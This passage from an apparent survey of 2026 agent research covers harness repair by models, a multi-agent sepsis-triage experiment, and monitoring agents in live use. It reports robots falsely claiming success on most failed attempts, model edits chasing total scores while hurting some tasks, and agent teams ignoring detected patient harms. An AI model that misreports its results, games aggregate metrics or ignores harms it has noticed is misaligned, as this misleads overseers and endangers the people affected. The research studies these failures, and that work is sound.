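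GPT-5.6 Sol raised the hidden score from 29.7 to 46.3, and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 45.8. A combination of human-built harnesses scored 47.5. About four fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from search tasks, for which the original harness had no web search tool. Its score on office tasks rose by only 3.2 points. On general tasks, it beat the human-built harness by 3.1 points, or two tasks out of 64.

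The hidden tasks prevent a model from succeeding by memorizing answers, but they come from the same five benchmarks as the visible ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness has separate procedures for the two office benchmarks, which might not help with other office work. Three of the four models whose harnesses were used to select tasks also took the top three places, so the selection may have favored their style of repair. Huang and colleagues ran each model once and didn't compare the gains with those from extra attempts in the original harness.

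An average can also rise while performance on some tasks falls. When GLM-5.2 carried out the tasks, Qwen3.7-Max's edits raised the overall score from 38.0 to 42.7 but cut the score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9. Huang and colleagues reviewed the edits and found that even GPT-5.6 Sol tended to react to total scores instead of working out why runs had failed.

### Testing a diagnosis in teams of agents

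*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested a diagnosis by changing how a team of AI agents was organized. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible on the test data. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

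Teams using Claude Mythos Preview scored about 59 points lower than a single agent with the same model. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but about one point for Sonnet 4.6. Transcripts suggested that responsibility was diffuse in the teams. Team members tested the whole program less often, and when they noticed missed cases, they more often ignored them or left them to another agent.

If that diagnosis is right, giving one agent clear responsibility should help. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this and several other changes, running each model in each arrangement about 30 times. The table shows the average gain over the ordinary team, and how much of that gain disappears after adjusting for whether any agent tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

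| Change | Gain in safety score (points) | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% |
| Safety lead who may edit any file | 26.4 | 76% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% |

Peer review among the programmers did not reliably help, even when the prompt told them to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible did not reliably help either. Combining the lead with the specification helped most reliably. The specification probably worked by making each agent more cautious, since it hardly changed how often the agents tested the program.

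The experiment with the safety lead is stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the adjusted figures, which rest on correlations. A language model labeled the transcripts knowing how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same combination usually helped, but testing, finding and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the agents were Claude models. Every gain in safety also raised costs, so an operator with different priorities might not consider every change a repair.

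### Agents in live use

In live use, there is no answer key for checking whether an agent succeeded. The agent's own report is a poor substitute, since the robots in *LEAF* claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts at two visually difficult tasks. Ordinary software monitoring isn't enough either, because a run can end normally and still fail, as Wang, Pei and colleagues note in *Agent System Operations* (2026).

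Operators therefore combine several kinds of evidence. They track errors, delays, costs and tool calls automatically, collect complaints and ratings, and read some transcripts. Few users give feedback, and those who do mostly report severe problems. Anthropic suggests reading a sample of transcripts every week. Transcripts may contain private data, so an operator may have to remove names and payment details before engineers can read them, and reproduce the failure with an invented customer's details.

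A small weekly sample will usually miss rare failures. Reading more of the conversations with complaints, large refunds or repeated tool errors will find more failures, but only a random sample gives a fair estimate of how common they are.

Outside services also change. In one replay from *Repair or Resample?*, Wikipedia had received too many requests and refused one that it had answered in the original run. Operators should therefore run regression tests on a schedule as well as after changes to the agent.

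A monitor that intervenes during a run also needs testing. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a critic interrupted agents that seemed likely to fail. The success rate of Qwen-3-8B on GAIA fell from 18.9% to between 8.9% and 14.5%, depending on the type of intervention. On a question from another benchmark, the agent had the right answer immediately but changed it after three interruptions.

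The most direct test of a repair in live use is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version. Anthropic notes that such tests can take days or weeks. For rare failures, they need far more traffic than most agents have. For example, showing that a repair cut failures from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 1 in 2,000 would take roughly 47,000 conversations with each version. It is therefore usually quicker to recreate the failure as a test task and run both versions on it many times.
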